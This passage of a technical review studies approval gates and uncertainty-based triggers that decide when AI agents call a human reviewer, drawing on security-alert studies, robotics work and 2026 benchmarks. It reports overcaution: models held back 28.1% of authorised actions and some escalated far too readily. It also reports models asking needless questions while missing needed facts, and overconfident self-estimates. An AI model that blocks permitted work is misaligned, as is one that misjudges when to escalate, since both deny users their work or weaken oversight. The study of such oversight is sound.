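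Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's network for attacks, face a much lower base rate. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analysed 115 million alerts from the centre at an American supercomputing facility and classified the causes of the 14.4 million raised between December 2020 and July 2022. Of those, only 1,114, or about 0.01%, came from successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts, and the cause of 24% was unknown.

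The remaining 49% were benign triggers, where the rule correctly detected an event with an innocent explanation. For example, 2.7 million alerts came from security tests the centre itself had arranged. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also found that security staff reported high rates of false alarms that they had to check by hand. At an approval gate, a benign trigger is a false alarm because the action is harmless, even though the rule worked as written. The remedy is to give the trigger more context, such as a list of approved tests.

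The 0.01% figure counts alerts rather than attacks, and a single break-in caused 1,101 of the 1,114 real alerts. An analyst would have needed to notice only one of those 1,101. Even so, automatic blocking left a team of nine with about 13,764 alerts a day, which would take 229 hours to review at one minute each. At an approval gate, each unread alert would hold up an action instead of just adding to a backlog, as it does in a security centre.

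Precision can improve a great deal and still be low. Uetz and colleagues cite one security centre that began combining evidence before calling an analyst. This raised the share of its alerts that were true from 7% to 33%, which left two-thirds false.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when the alarm is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance.

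*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching for failures on a gauge that was hard to read. Some students had an automatic alarm to help them detect failures, and others had no help. Failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One version of the alarm caught all 40 but also gave 32 false alarms. Another missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms.

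Students whose alarm gave false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students whose alarm missed failures or students with no alarm. They also tracked the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent. Silence always meant there was no failure, but they apparently kept checking the gauge. Misses seemed to affect only reliance.

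In a later experiment, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*) also found that an alarm's precision affected how much people trusted it when it was silent. A developer who distrusts a gate's noisy trigger might start checking unflagged actions too, which would add to the work of review.

The students' false-alarm version was right 56% of the time, far more often than one in 29. But the students still responded to 93% of its real alarms, so the experiment doesn't show that people simply stop listening. Studies of drivers are also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that several found false alarms made drivers less likely to heed warnings, while others found similar responses at different false alarm rates.

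### When a missed catastrophe outweighs false alarms

Many industries accept false alarms on purpose. Designers set thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the fail-safe approach. For AI agents, the equivalent argument is that one destroyed database is worse than any number of unnecessary clicks.

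The cost rule supports this argument when L is large and the reviewer stays reliable. Suppose a harmful action would cost $50,000 and the reviewer stops half of the harmful actions that reach the gate. If one alarm in 29 is real, each $1 review prevents about $870 of expected loss.

Lowering the threshold further can also be worthwhile. Suppose a lower threshold catches 19 of the 20 harmful actions instead of 18, but fires on 20% of harmless actions instead of 5%. The team has 1,498 more alarms to review, only one of which is real. The extra reviews cost $1,498 and prevent an average of $25,000 in losses.

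But the reviewer now has almost four times as many requests to read, and may read each one less carefully. At the higher threshold, the trigger flagged 18 harmful actions and the reviewer stopped half of them, or nine. At the lower threshold it flags 19, so the reviewer has to catch at least 47.4% of them to stop nine. If the reviewer catches only 40%, an average of 7.6 are stopped, and the lower threshold both lets more harm through and costs more. This holds for any value of L, because L multiplies the losses at both thresholds equally. Lowering the threshold prevents more harm only if it raises the trigger's catch rate multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate.

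The 2013 data breach at the retailer Target may be an example of a warning lost among false alarms. Yang and colleagues recount that the company's security systems raised alerts in time but its staff did not act on them. This case doesn't show how much false alarms contributed to the failure.

A lower threshold also can't catch harm that leaves no trace in the signal. At the supercomputing facility, four of the 11 successful attacks in the alert period produced no relevant network alert. In some of them, the attacker logged in with a real user's account and took a small amount of data, which looked like normal use.

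*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing a threshold based on how many alarms the staff can handle. This protects the reviewer's catch rate but treats the number of staff as fixed. In the $50,000 example, before scrutiny declines, each additional review costs $1 and prevents $17 of expected loss. In a case like that, the team should consider adding a reviewer before raising the threshold.

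## Model uncertainty at each step as a reason to call a person

A program can also score the model's uncertainty about each proposed action and call a person if the score passes a threshold. This per-step uncertainty gate needs no list of dangerous commands. However, uncertainty at a step is a poor guide to whether a person's help would improve the result, and over a long task the gate often calls a person even when nothing is wrong.

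### From token probabilities to a threshold

A language model writes text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives the tokens in a four-token command probabilities of 90%, 80%, 95% and 50%, the sequence probability is their product, 34%. Each further token lowers the product, so long commands look more doubtful than short ones. Perplexity corrects for length by dividing 1 by the geometric mean of the probabilities. It is 1.31 for this command, and would be 1 if the model were certain of every token. Mean token entropy also accounts for the tokens the model did not choose. It is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each position, and high when it spreads the probability over many.

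In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) built a gate from these scores. A small model proposes each action, and if its uncertainty is above a threshold, a larger model chooses the action instead. They used scores from 100 earlier tasks to find the threshold at which the larger model would have been called a chosen number of times per task. This controls how often the larger model is called but doesn't account for how serious each mistake would be. An approval gate can use the same mechanism, with a person in place of the larger model.

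Another kind of score measures agreement among samples. The program asks the model for the same step ten times, and if seven answers are to delete a folder and three are to archive it, the disagreement shows that the model is uncertain. The program has to group equivalent answers, which is harder for actions than for sentences. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with its own experiments, that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task.

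The model can also rate its own confidence, either by stating a number or by answering whether the step is correct, in which case the program reads off the probability of the answer "True". Stated numbers may carry little information. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that one model, Gemma, stated a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps, and no threshold can tell those steps apart. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes thresholds of this kind as simple but brittle.

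### Robots that ask for help

Before coding agents became common, robotics researchers were already using a model's uncertainty as a reason to call a person. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask for this kind of help.

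KnowNo has a language model list four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and reads the probability the model gives to each option's letter. It then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. It sets a cutoff using the probabilities the model gave to the right answers in 400 scenarios where those answers were known. For a success target of 85%, roughly 85% of those right answers pass the cutoff. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option above the cutoff, acts if one remains, and asks a person to choose if several do.

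Suppose the cutoff is 20%. If the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, both exceed the cutoff and the robot asks. If it gives them 75% and 15%, only the plastic bowl does, so the robot uses it without asking.

The success guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because the robot asks for help more often when the model is poor. In a kitchen task, it needed help in 67% of scenarios with the model PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5. The guarantee holds only if the person answers faithfully every time.

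For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration example by the model's lowest confidence in a right answer at any step. The cutoff must be low enough to keep the right answer throughout the task, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. In a test with a success target of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials.

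Many of these questions were probably worth asking. The researchers had revealed only some of the person's food preferences, so the person knew things the robot could not work out. But KnowNo guarantees a success rate without limiting the number of interruptions. Ren and colleagues suggest that later work could minimise interruptions directly.

### How false alarms accumulate

A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps an agent takes on one task. Suppose a gate stops an agent at 5% of harmless steps, and a trajectory has 50 steps, all harmless. If the steps are independent, the chance of no stops is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The gate therefore stops about 92% of such trajectories at least once. The average is 50 × 5%, or 2.5 stops per trajectory.

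The table gives the share of faultless trajectories that a gate would stop at least once, for different lengths and false alarm rates.

| Steps | 5% per step | 1% per step | 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% | 18% |

An agent with a 1% false alarm rate at each step will seldom finish a 200-step task without stopping, even though that rate may look excellent in a test on single steps.

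Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that meets an unfamiliar file format may be unsure every time it touches the file. Suppose the gate stops the agent at 41% of steps in the one trajectory in ten that involves such a file, and at 1% of steps in the others. The overall rate is still 5%, with an average of 2.5 stops per trajectory. But the gate now stops only 46% of faultless trajectories at least once, because most of the stops occur in the unusual ones, at about 20 each.

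Correlation therefore changes who gets interrupted but not the total number of stops. It also lets the gate save work by grouping related alarms. If the agent stops 20 times over one file format, the reviewer could explain the format once and let the remaining steps proceed. Independent alarms can't be grouped this way because each one concerns a separate question.

Correlation can also spread alarms evenly across trajectories. If the gate tends to trigger at regular intervals, for example whenever the agent begins a new subtask, almost every trajectory has two or three alarms.

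### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated trajectories

A designer could try to reduce the number of stops by combining the step scores into one estimate for the whole task and calling a person only when that estimate is low. But Lin and colleagues show with a simple counterexample that calibrated step scores do not guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole task. Step scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the steps with 90% confidence succeed.

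Two agents can report the same calibrated confidence at each step and still differ in how often they complete the task. Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, the outcome of each depends on the same toss of a fair coin, and the agent reports 50% confidence at each step. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task always fails. The reports are calibrated in both cases, because each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

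For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is:

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁·p₂ is right only when ρ is zero, and the possible error grows with the length of the task. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any failed step ruins the task, independence implies a success rate of 61%. The true rate could be as high as 99% if all the failures fall in the same trajectories, or as low as 50% if no trajectory has more than one. The link between step success and task success is weaker still when agents can retry a failed step, because a failed step no longer necessarily ruins the task.

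Lin and colleagues measured the effect on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, they multiplied the success rates of the first 20 steps to estimate how many trajectories would get that far without a wrong step. The estimate was 49%, but the actual figure was 62%. The estimate was too low because correct steps tended to occur in the same trajectories.

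The agent also stated at each step how likely it was to complete the task. Lin and colleagues compared these forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success is ranked above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On ALFWorld, Qwen's stated confidence scored 0.533 and the step number 0.755. For Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence scored 0.293 and the step number 0.768, so higher confidence tended to accompany failure. The step number did well because successful attempts finished early, while failing ones continued towards the 50-step limit.

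A pooled score also doesn't show how the error changes over a task. Qwen's forecasts were 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. A gate that called a person whenever the forecast fell below a fixed level would have done so too often at the start and too rarely near the end, when most of the remaining attempts were failing.

The models' stated confidence in single actions gave little warning of errors either. In trajectories with an error, the first wrong step came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Average stated confidence in that step was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama, so a gate that called a person when confidence fell below 80% would probably have missed many of these errors.

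These two models are small, and the results were more mixed on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. The stated confidence of a larger Qwen model ranked outcomes slightly better than the step number but was less well calibrated, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The stated confidence of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked outcomes clearly better than the step number but was much worse calibrated. Gemini's attempts averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number provided little information. A team should therefore compare an agent's stated confidence with the step number on its own tasks before basing a gate on that confidence.

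### Doubt, failure and the value of stepping in

A single uncertainty score doesn't separate three questions that often have different answers: whether the model is unsure, whether the task will fail, and whether stepping in now would help.

| Situation | Is the model unsure? | Will the task fail? | Would stepping in help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two good names for a variable | Yes | No | No |
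| Confidently using last year's price list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trying to reach a supplier's website that has shut down | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Inviting "Sam" when two colleagues have that name | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

Calling a person is worthwhile only if their intervention would improve the outcome. Lin and colleagues express this as the intervention advantage, which is the expected value of the outcome if someone intervenes at this point minus the expected value if the agent continues. For an approval gate, the cost rule already measures this as the loss a review prevents minus the costs of the review and of wrong refusals. A score that predicts failure estimates only p, not the catch rate s or the loss L.

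In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld tasks to a chosen point and compared what happened when the agent continued, handed the task to an expert program, or quit. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was the best action at 46% and quitting was best at 48%. Where quitting was best, the expert could not rescue the task either, so calling it would have added a fee without saving the task.

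Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the quality of the decisions unchanged. Recalibration changes the steps' scores but keeps their order, so thresholds can select exactly the same groups of steps as before.

A score trained to predict how much a handover would help worked better. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a failure-based trigger handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of handovers handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. Part of the gain may have come from better decisions about when to quit. The advantage was smaller on a science simulation and slight on two sets of reasoning questions, where the helper was the same model checking its own answer.

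*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) proves that when agents use an uncertainty signal to decide when to use extra computation, no rule based on the signal alone can avoid a net loss in every setting. The same signal value can come from states where the extra computation helps and from states where it does harm, and the mix varies between tasks and models. A threshold chosen in one setting may therefore work poorly in another.

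### Correcting an agent at every step

Li and colleagues measured the value of stepping in more thoroughly than earlier work. They recorded 1,864 trajectories by two agents, built on Gemma and Qwen models, on the benchmarks ALFWorld, WebShop (an online shop) and AppWorld (where agents write code to operate simulated apps). For every step except the last, they replayed the trajectory up to that step, inserted a correction, and let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, including endings for steps that no trigger would have selected.

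The researchers tried four kinds of correction: the agent reflected on its progress, a critic checked the work and suggested a next action, a stronger model chose the next action, or an adviser gave guidance based on a note of common mistakes. At each step, they also computed 14 uncertainty estimates from the model's token probabilities.

On AppWorld, the 14 estimates together identified failing trajectories with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. They were much worse at finding the step to correct. Li and colleagues ranked the steps in each failed trajectory by uncertainty and by how much the adviser's guidance improved the result. The median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15 for the best estimator, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For every estimator, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the trajectories.

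The estimators that best detected failure were not the best at finding steps where a correction would help. The probability that the model gave to "True" when asked about its own step was among the weakest failure detectors for Gemma, yet it was the most consistent at finding those steps. The signal was weak, but it picked the best step more often than chance did for every agent and type of correction.

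Finding the first mistake was not a good way to choose where to intervene. On average, a correction helped less at a step that a judge had marked as wrong than at one marked as right. In trajectories that could still be rescued, the first error the judge identified was usually in the last third, while the steps where a correction helped most were in the middle. A person called only after a visible error may therefore arrive late.

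Corrections also lowered scores when made at a random step of a successful AppWorld trajectory. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. The true harm may be somewhat smaller, because these trajectories already had full marks and random variation in the replay could only lower their scores.

The best moment to intervene also depended on the kind of correction. The four kinds could rescue moderately similar sets of trajectories, but their best moments to intervene were barely correlated (0.02 to 0.19). A threshold that works well for calling a stronger model may therefore work badly for calling a person.

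### An accurate critic that made agents worse

A better failure detector does not remove the difficulty. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure while an agent worked, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning.

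On HotpotQA, these interventions reduced the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38% and at best left GLM-4.7's unchanged. The largest gain was 2.8 percentage points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where it rarely succeeded anyway. MiniMax lost at least 30 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants, but that set had only 30 tasks.

To explain the difference, Vasudev and colleagues count rescues and disruptions. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of would-be successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by:

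p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·(r + d) is greater than d, so intervention helps only if:

p > d/(r + d)

In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the interventions turned 12% of failures into successes and 56% of successes into failures. At these rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of its tasks. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the interventions raised its success rate. For an agent that failed half its tasks, the same rates would turn 6% of all tasks into successes and 28% into failures, lowering the success rate by 22 percentage points.

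The formula is an accounting identity, so it must fit the pilot that supplied r and d. The 202-task run was the real test, and its result was also positive. But with a success rate of about 11%, a 50-task pilot contains only about five successes per attempt, so the 56% estimate is very rough. A pilot for a reliable agent contains few failures, which makes r hard to estimate.

Prediction quality mattered little. On HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of questions correctly without intervention and 51% with the critic. Intervening at random steps with the same frequency gave 49%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have reached the right answer immediately. After one rollback, the agent often abandoned a correct answer, changed its approach and triggered further interventions.

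Even perfect prediction would have gained only 4 to 8 points, because rolling back a step could not rescue many of the failing attempts. Always choosing the better of two finished attempts would have gained 7 to 11 points. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend comparing finished attempts when an intervention is more likely to spoil a success than to rescue a failure.

### From automated corrections to human reviewers

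Li et al. and Vasudev et al. tested automated corrections, with no human reviewer in either experiment, so their rates of rescue and disruption are not a sound basis for predicting what a person would achieve.

A person could do much better, because reviewers may know what the user wants or have the authority to change the task. Approving an action also leaves the agent's plan intact, whereas every correction in the experiments gave the agent something new to react to. But a rejection is much like a rollback, because the agent loses its chosen action and has to find another. Wrongly rejecting a step could make the agent abandon a good plan in the same way.

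The experiments also scored agents on whether they completed tasks, so failing harmlessly counted the same as failing after deleting a customer's files. The scores don't reflect the value of a reviewer who prevents the deletion when the task still fails. The results are therefore stronger evidence about gates meant to improve an agent's work than about gates meant to prevent serious damage.

Any reviewer's rescues have to be weighed against its disruptions, and a human reviewer adds a cost for each stop. Suppose a completed task is worth $20 and an agent fails 20% of the time. The gate stops each trajectory 2.5 times on average, at $1 per review. Over a whole trajectory, the reviewer rescues 40% of failures and spoils 2% of successes. The rescues are worth $1.60 per task and the disruptions cost $0.32, so the gate adds $1.28 in value but costs $2.50 in reviews. It would pay for itself only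 if a completed task were worth more than about $39.

The weak link between the agent's uncertainty and the steps where help is useful probably carries over in part to human helpers, because the uncertainty scores come from the agent alone and contain no information about who will answer the call. The best moment to call differed among four automated helpers, so it would be surprising if a person's best moments matched the agent's most uncertain ones. But people might be good at resolving particular kinds of doubt, so this needs testing.

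A team could test it in a sandbox by randomly assigning tasks to run with or without the gate and comparing the results. Reviewers should also see some steps where the gate did not open. Otherwise the team cannot tell whether the uncertain steps were better places to intervene than any others. The sample need not be as large as 82,000, but small samples leave wide margins of error. If a reviewer rescues five of 20 failures, the true rescue rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%.

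### Where uncertainty does help

Uncertainty can still identify finished trajectories worth inspecting. An AUROC of 0.73 is far from perfect but better than random selection, and an inspection at the end cannot disrupt the work.

Piatrashyn and colleagues report better results for per-step gates. In their ALFWorld experiments, token-based uncertainty scores separated right from wrong actions, as judged by another model, with an AUROC of about 0.7. A small Qwen model succeeded on 68.3% of tasks alone and 80.8% when it passed its uncertain steps to GPT-5.2, which succeeded on 78.3% alone. They found that handing over about 15% of decisions could match the larger model's performance.

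Much of this gain came from having a better helper. The small model still reached 77.0% when it handed over steps at random, with the same target number of calls. Choosing the steps by uncertainty added about four points. A gate with a modest advantage over chance can be justified when the helper is a larger model that costs a few cents per call, but the advantage must be larger when the helper is a person who charges for a minute of work.

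Training a trigger directly on the results of interventions produces larger gains. Li and colleagues used their 82,000 endings to train a trigger called VoS, which combines all 14 uncertainty estimates to predict how much a correction would help at each step. They gave it a harm budget, a limit on the share of successful trajectories it may disturb, and used training data to set that limit between 5% and 30%. VoS improved on the unassisted agents in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by an average of 7.8 points. Removing the limit reduced the gain in nine of the 12.

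The training target mattered more than the signals. With Gemma on AppWorld, the agent completed 69.0% of tasks unassisted and 69.3% with a trigger that was trained to predict failure and allowed to roll back finished trajectories. When the same trigger was trained on the measured effect of corrections, the agent completed 73.4%. The gain for Qwen on AppWorld was about one point, so there are large differences within the average.

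Few teams could get enough interventions from human reviewers to train such a trigger from scratch. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran only a quarter of the additional trial interventions, choosing those where the estimates were least certain, and kept 92% of the gain. A team could use the same approach to decide which steps to show its reviewers during a trial.

The strongest reason to call a person is uncertainty about what the user wants, because the user has the missing information. Asking the user often doesn't resolve uncertainty about the next token, which may come from a choice between two equally good wordings or from a gap in the model's knowledge that a search would fill faster than a person could.

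Researchers have begun to measure doubt about what the user wants separately from doubt about the answer. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) has the model write a clarifying question and sample ten possible user replies. It then groups replies with the same meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. If nine out of ten agree, the request is probably clear, even if the model is unsure of its answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent report several kinds of uncertainty at each step instead of one. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has the agent ask only if it expects the answer to narrow down the user's goal and improve its later actions.

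Token probabilities can miss doubt about what the user meant. Once an agent has picked one of two colleagues called Sam, it may write the address, the subject line and the rest of the invitation with near certainty at every token. A gate based on those probabilities would not call a person, although one question at the start would have settled which Sam the user meant.

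## How readily models escalate of their own accord

A model can stop and send a person a question on its own, instead of relying on the surrounding program to involve someone. How readily it does so depends on the model, how the choice is presented and what is needed from the person.

### Three kinds of question

Suppose an agent is booking a trip for a sales manager. It could ask her which day she wants to come home, whether it may buy a $90 train ticket, or which of two routes is less likely to be delayed.

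The first two are the kinds that Pochampally separates, requests for a missing fact and requests for permission. Only the manager knows the return date, so her answer must give the agent something it lacked. Her permission adds nothing if she has already told the agent to buy any ticket under $100. The question about the routes asks her to make a decision, which helps only if she can judge the delays better than the agent can, and not if she would look at the same timetable.

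A missing fact can be too trivial to ask about. An agent booking a 20-minute journey may not know whether the manager prefers a window seat, but she would probably rather it picked a seat than asked her.

Agents often mix these kinds of question. In a follow-up experiment, Pochampally answered every question from an agent with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent went ahead after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission and 65% of questions that offered an alternative. It went ahead after only 33% of questions about timing, where an approve button is little use because the agent needs to know when to act.

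### When models hand over a decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how readily models hand over decisions. They tested eight models, two from each of four families, on five sets of recorded human decisions. In four of the sets, the models had to predict whether hotel guests would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The fifth set, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, was a secondary check.

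Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction. In the second, the model saw its prediction and chose to act on it or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different levels of accuracy and used it to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

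The last column of the table converts that accuracy into a cost ratio, using the threshold for a perfect reviewer. For the model's behaviour to be right, a mistake would have to cost that many times as much as a review.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
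| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A value over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right.

Any other value in the table can be too high for one job and too low for another. For example, GPT-5-nano would usually escalate a decision that it has an 85% chance of getting right. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, acting has an expected cost of 0.15 × 4, or 0.6 reviews, so GPT-5-nano over-escalates. If a mistake costs 20 times as much, acting has an expected cost of three reviews and escalating is prudent. GPT-5-mini would usually act in both cases, which is right only in the first.

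A model's size did not predict how readily it escalated. The larger Qwen model had a threshold 25 percentage points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini had a threshold 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's. A team that upgrades to a larger model from the same family could therefore send its reviewers far more or far fewer requests without changing any rules.

These thresholds are only rough summaries. An ideal agent would escalate every decision below its threshold and none above it, but several models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased. A model could therefore have the right threshold and still make many poor choices on either side of it.

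### What models assume about their own accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hint, so that each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred that estimate from how often the model escalated. If a model escalated 30% of loan decisions without a hint, and had also escalated 30% when the hint put its accuracy at 85%, they took 85% as its own estimate. This assumes that removing the hint changes nothing else about how the model decides.

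By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but they were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Overconfidence does not always lead to too few escalations. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, at 97%, but was still among the models least likely to act on their own.

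### Stating the costs and training the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the models' behaviour. They told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. At that ratio, a model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
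|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs did little for Qwen unless it could also reason about them. With reasoning alone, Qwen made more accurate predictions, but it escalated less and acted on too many doubtful predictions. With both stated costs and reasoning, it still chose wrongly about one time in five. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their results are less certain.

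Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, worked much better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the hint, work out the error rate and multiply it by the cost ratio. If the result is above 1, acting has a higher expected cost than escalating. For example, an accuracy of 91% means an error rate of 9%, so the model should act when the ratio is 4 (a result of 0.36) and escalate when it is 20 (a result of 1.8). After fine-tuning, the model chose correctly 98% to 100% of the time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

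Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually as a figure between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates how well it did, because the exact accuracy hardly matters at most of the cost ratios tested. When a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, the model should escalate unless it is more than 98% accurate, so a guess between 75% and 85% nearly always leads to the right choice. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

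The model had learned to do the calculation but not to estimate its own accuracy. A program can do the calculation in one line, so the accuracy estimate is the part worth improving. A shop could take the estimate from its records and tell its agent, for example, that 96% of its past decisions on refunds under $50 were correct. Shaikh used labelled examples to train such an estimate for a small coding model that could hand work to a larger one. At the same cost, this did better than deciding whether to hand over only after the small model had finished.

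The experiments share the theory's assumptions that costs are fixed and known and that the person is always right. They covered only choices between two options, while a coding agent has many possible next steps. Newer models have since replaced the eight that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested, and may have quite different thresholds. The variation within model families is a good reason to measure each new model instead of assuming it behaves like the last.

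### Too many questions and too few

Results from benchmarks published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether models ask too much or too little, largely because some benchmarks give the model all the facts it needs and others withhold them.

Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, gave models 106 workplace scenarios, each with a proposed action and the evidence for and against it. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models wrongly held back 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed only 1.0% of unsafe ones. In one scenario, an agent was about to send a single debt notice, and 24 of the 30 combinations held it back even though signed checks had confirmed its legal basis, the person's eligibility and the procedure.

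The instructions may have encouraged this caution, because they told the models to ask when an action was external or sensitive, among other things, and a debt notice is both. The authorised scenarios may also have been harder than the unsafe ones. The 28.1% figure rose to 41.1% when Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three raters, and fell to 19.4% without 17 scenarios in which software had added risk warnings by matching keywords. Unsafe approvals stayed below 2% throughout, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

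More reasoning did not consistently help. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite held back 30% of authorised actions, up from 14%, while GPT-5.4 nano held back 45%, down from 80%. The instructions gave no cost ratio, and without one, even lengthy reasoning may not establish how much caution the task requires.

Models made the opposite mistake when facts were missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated person for them. The benchmark scores precision (P), the share of questions that concern a missing fact, and recall (R), the share of missing facts that the agent asks about. It combines them as:

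Ask-F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

This metric penalises needless questions heavily. An agent that asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and recovers four of five missing facts scores 14.5%.

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts and completed 39% of the tasks, compared with 91% when it had all the facts from the start. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing facts and completed 5% of the tasks. On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the missing facts. Between 44% and 74% of the models' questions were irrelevant, so the models asked unnecessary questions while failing to ask about many of the facts they needed.

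Because every task had missing facts, the benchmark can't measure how often an agent interrupts to ask questions when none are needed. It also counts a sensible question as irrelevant if it doesn't match a fact the researchers removed.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, operating computers for simulated users. Of 609 questions the agents asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about no requirement at all. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably welcome. On tasks that involved an action, agents asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review it first, and in 16% of runs where the user told them to act.

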